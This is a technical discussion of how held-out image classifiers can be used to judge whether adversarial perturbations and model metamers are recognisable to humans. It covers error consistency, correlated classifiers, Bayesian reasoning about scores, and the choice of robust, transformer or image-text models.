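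About 25 networks outside the group then labelled each metamer. They still recognised late-stage metamers from the two convolutional groups, which is unusual because late-stage metamers had previously mostly scored below 20%. They recognised metamers from the ordinary transformers much less often. Metamers from the robust transformers looked natural, but other networks recognised them less often than those from the convolutional groups.

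These differences can't be due to training data alone, because all the networks were trained on ImageNet. Architecture affects what a group of networks agrees on and how accurately other networks classify the result. The robust transformers also produced pictures that look good to a person but score poorly with held-out networks. But Lukas and colleagues judged appearance with examples and automatic measures of image quality, and did not run a labelling experiment with people.

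Their averages also show how much recognition can depend on the choice of classifier. Mean recognition was 47.7% for early-stage metamers, 54.7% for middle-stage ones and 41.9% for late-stage ones, with a spread of 22 to 25 percentage points around each mean. If that spread is the standard deviation between classifiers, a randomly chosen network could easily score 20 points above or below the average. The 56% from VGG-16 may therefore depend as much on VGG-16 as on the perturbations.

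### Agreement between classifiers

Two classifiers can have equal scores and succeed on different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compare observers picture by picture and call the result error consistency. They measure it with Cohen's kappa, the same statistic that could compare VGG-16 with a person. For two observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the agreement to expect by chance is

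$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Suppose two classifiers both score 56%. By chance, they would both be right or both be wrong on about 51% of the pictures. If they actually agreed in this way on 85%, kappa would be $(0.85-0.51)/(1-0.51)$, or about 0.7. When the accuracies are equal, kappa is also the correlation between whether one classifier is right and whether the other is.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found that convolutional networks were remarkably consistent with one another in their errors, whatever their architecture, but that their consistency with people was little above chance. A follow-up, *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (2021), covered a wider range of networks and found that most still tended to make the same errors, even when their training methods were very different. Consistency with people often improved when the training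 set was 10 to 1,000 times larger.

Both papers used altered photographs, so the size of the effect may differ for rescaled perturbations. But they give a reason to doubt that DenseNet-121 or BN-Inception would be an independent check on VGG-16. Scores from those two networks would mainly show whether 56% is typical of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

High agreement between two classifiers isn't always a fault. If both recognised exactly the pictures that people recognise, their kappa would be 1, and either would be an excellent substitute for a human observer. Agreement causes trouble on pictures that people can't recognise, where a correct label wrongly suggests that they can. Suppose that each classifier labels 40% of these pictures correctly. If their successes were independent, both would be right on 16% of the pictures. If both were right on 33%, the correlation between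 their successes would be about 0.7.

Such a correlation greatly reduces the value of adding classifiers. Suppose $K$ classifiers estimate human recognisability, each with an error of variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. Their average has an error with variance

$$\frac{s^2}{K}\big[1+(K-1)r\big].$$

The average of $K_{\text{eff}}$ independent classifiers would have variance $s^2/K_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent classifiers that the group is worth:

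$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)r}.$$

For four classifiers with $r = 0.7$, this is $4/3.1$, or about 1.3.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 4 classifiers | Worth of 25 classifiers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 25 | none |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The correlations are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for rescaled perturbations. The arithmetic still shows why the CIFAR-10 scores, which are averages over four classifiers, might be little more reliable as a guide to human recognition than a score from one. If the classifiers were strongly related, an average over even 25 of them would be less reliable than an average over two independent ones.

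### How much a high score should change someone's mind

No one has labelled the averaged CW perturbations, on which VGG-16 scored 38%. A high score on such pictures could mean either that people can recognise the content or that the pictures contain only cues that machines use. Suppose someone thinks these explanations are equally likely beforehand.

Let a held-out classifier have a probability of 0.9 of scoring high if people can recognise the content. If there are only machine cues, let the probability be 0.6 for a classifier related to the source models, which has probably learned the same cues, and 0.2 for an unrelated one. These numbers are invented for the example. By Bayes' rule, a high score from the related classifier raises the probability of recognisable content to

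$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.6}=0.60,$$

and a high score from the unrelated classifier raises it to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.2}\approx0.82 .$$

Both classifiers respond equally well to recognisable content, but the unrelated one provides much stronger evidence because it gives fewer false alarms.

If a second classifier also scores high, and it is unrelated to both the source models and the first unrelated classifier, the odds become $4.5 \times 4.5$, or about 20 to 1, and the probability rises to 95%. If the second classifier is so closely related to the first that it always gives the same result, it adds no evidence.

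Low scores are harder to interpret. With the same numbers, a low score from the unrelated classifier reduces the probability of recognisable content from 50% to 11%. But VGG-16 copes badly with noise, so it might have only a 0.2 chance of giving a high score to a faint object that people can recognise. Machine cues alone have the same chance of producing a high score, so a low score would leave the probability at 50%. The near-chance scores on single-model perturbations could therefore be uninformative, even with an unrelated classifier.

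The false-alarm rates are most worth measuring, and they can be measured with pictures that people can't recognise. In Borji's experiments with heavily altered photographs, a VGG-11 labelled nearly half of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while a VGG-16 eventually labelled none of the ImageNet pictures correctly. So a different architecture doesn't guarantee a low false-alarm rate, and a rate measured on one dataset may not apply to another.

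### Better classifiers for the test

Researchers can make the held-out classifier less like the source models in several ways, but each leaves something shared:

| Change | What it removes or weakens | What can remain shared |
|---|---|---|
| Different architecture | patterns caused by one design | training images, labels, useful cues in the data |
| Disjoint training images | effects of particular images | image source, class definitions, architecture |
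| Robust training | reliance on easily reversed patterns | training images, labels, architecture |
| Training on image-text pairs | a fixed list of classes and its labels | similar web photographs, common visual patterns |
| A panel of different classifiers | errors peculiar to one member | anything that all members learned |

#### Different architectures

A vision transformer would be a natural addition, because the PyTorchCV collection seems to have had none. It would not respond to patterns that exist only because the source models use convolution. Lukas and colleagues found a likely example, a repeating checkerboard in metamers from their robust convolutional networks. They attribute it to overlapping convolutions, and it resembles the grid Menn found when he averaged perturbations from one network.

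Lukas and colleagues suggest, however, that transformers may be more susceptible to accumulated noise. If so, a transformer could miss a shark that people can see in a noisy picture. Researchers should test the transformer on ordinary photographs with similar noise and contrast before relying on its score.

#### Disjoint training images

Training the source models on one half of a dataset and the held-out classifier on the other would prevent them from memorising the same images, but both halves would still contain the same kinds of photograph, labelled in the same way. Adversarial examples still transferred between models trained on different images in Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST experiment, and the perturbations for such models were still similar in BenShmuel's experiment.

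Splitting the data would therefore help only a little. It would also require retraining the source models, which is practical for MNIST and perhaps CIFAR-10 but would take a great deal of compute for 270 ImageNet networks. A classifier trained on photographs from another source would be more useful, provided it covers the same classes.

#### Robust classifiers

Menn and colleagues suggest why robust networks may depend more on visible features. When a network trains on adversarial examples, it learns to keep its loss steady under small changes to the input, which roughly means keeping its gradient small. Noise makes the gradient larger without helping classification, so training tends to remove the noise.

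They illustrate another effect with a linear classifier whose two inputs always have the same value $a$. Its output is

$$w_1a+w_2a=(w_1+w_2)a,$$

so only the sum of the weights matters. Weights of 3 and −2 give the same output as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. But if an attack raises the first input by 0.02 and lowers the second by 0.02, the first pair changes the output by 0.10 and the second pair by nothing. Keeping the gradient small favours the equal weights. On a photograph, this would make the classifier less sensitive to fine patterns of alternating light and dark and more sensitive to changes across a whole region.

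Tausani and colleagues ran the most direct recent comparison with people, and it supports using robust classifiers, which matched people more consistently than standard ones did. Both groups had the same six architectures and were trained on ImageNet, so the difference came from robust training. One of the robust networks was a VGG-16 with batch normalisation, which could easily replace the standard VGG-16.

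Relatedness also complicates this result, because four of the nine kinds of picture came from a robust ResNet-50. Robust observers may have recognised these pictures because they had learned features similar to that network's, while people may have recognised them because they looked more natural. This would raise the correlation even though the two groups recognised the pictures for partly different reasons. A test on averaged perturbations from ordinary networks would avoid this problem.

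Tausani and colleagues also conclude that robust training does not make a network's high-level invariances easier for people to interpret. Such training may mainly improve how a network responds to pixels and fine detail. Golan and colleagues state in the title of their 2026 paper that adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorisation.

#### Models trained on images and text

CLIP was trained without ImageNet's labels. A researcher can give it the names of the 20 candidate classes and take the one it scores as the best match for the image. CLIP differs from a classifier trained on ImageNet in its training images, labels and objective, so it is one of the less related classifiers available.

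It is unclear whether CLIP would be a stricter test than VGG-16. When CLIP did better than VGG-16 on Borji's altered ImageNet photographs, it may have found remnants of the object that a person could also find, or used cues that people miss. Without human answers to the same pictures, its higher score doesn't show that it is a better substitute for a person.

#### Panels

A small panel could contain a standard convolutional network, a robust one, a transformer and an image-text model. Researchers should report each classifier's score as well as the average. If only the standard network scored high, cues shared with the source models would be a likely explanation. Shared cues could explain high scores from all four only if very different kinds of training had produced the same cue.

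Researchers could choose the panel's members using pictures that people have already labelled, such as the 200 averaged BIM perturbations. They could prefer classifiers that match people well and rarely share false alarms, even if another panel would have higher scores or more members. They would then have to test the panel on other pictures.

### When agreement is a good sign

Related classifiers can still provide evidence that a perturbation contains real-world structure. If a convolutional network, a transformer and an image-text model all label a perturbation "shark", the cause is unlikely to be an accident of one network's training. The perturbation probably contains something that accompanies sharks in real photographs, though a person might not be able to see it.

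There is also some evidence that combining networks brings out features that people recognise. Single convolutional networks produce late-stage metamers that are mostly unrecognisable, but Lukas and colleagues obtained recognisable ones by requiring four different convolutional networks to agree. They argue that this removes each network's peculiarities and keeps the features needed for the task, which is similar to the reasoning behind averaged perturbations. It doesn't always work, however. The four networks in the transformer group also agreed, but the resulting pictures were neither natural nor recognisable.

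People learn from natural images too, and human labelling defined the ImageNet classes. Any classifier that resembles a person will therefore have some overlap with the source models. A network trained only on X-rays would be almost unrelated to them, but it couldn't recognise everyday objects such as teapots.

A good held-out classifier needs to agree with people more than it agrees with the source models. Researchers can measure each kind of agreement by comparing the classifier's answers with people's on all the pictures, and with the source models' on the pictures that people fail to recognise. A classifier trained on ImageNet could pass both tests even if one trained on entirely different data failed them.
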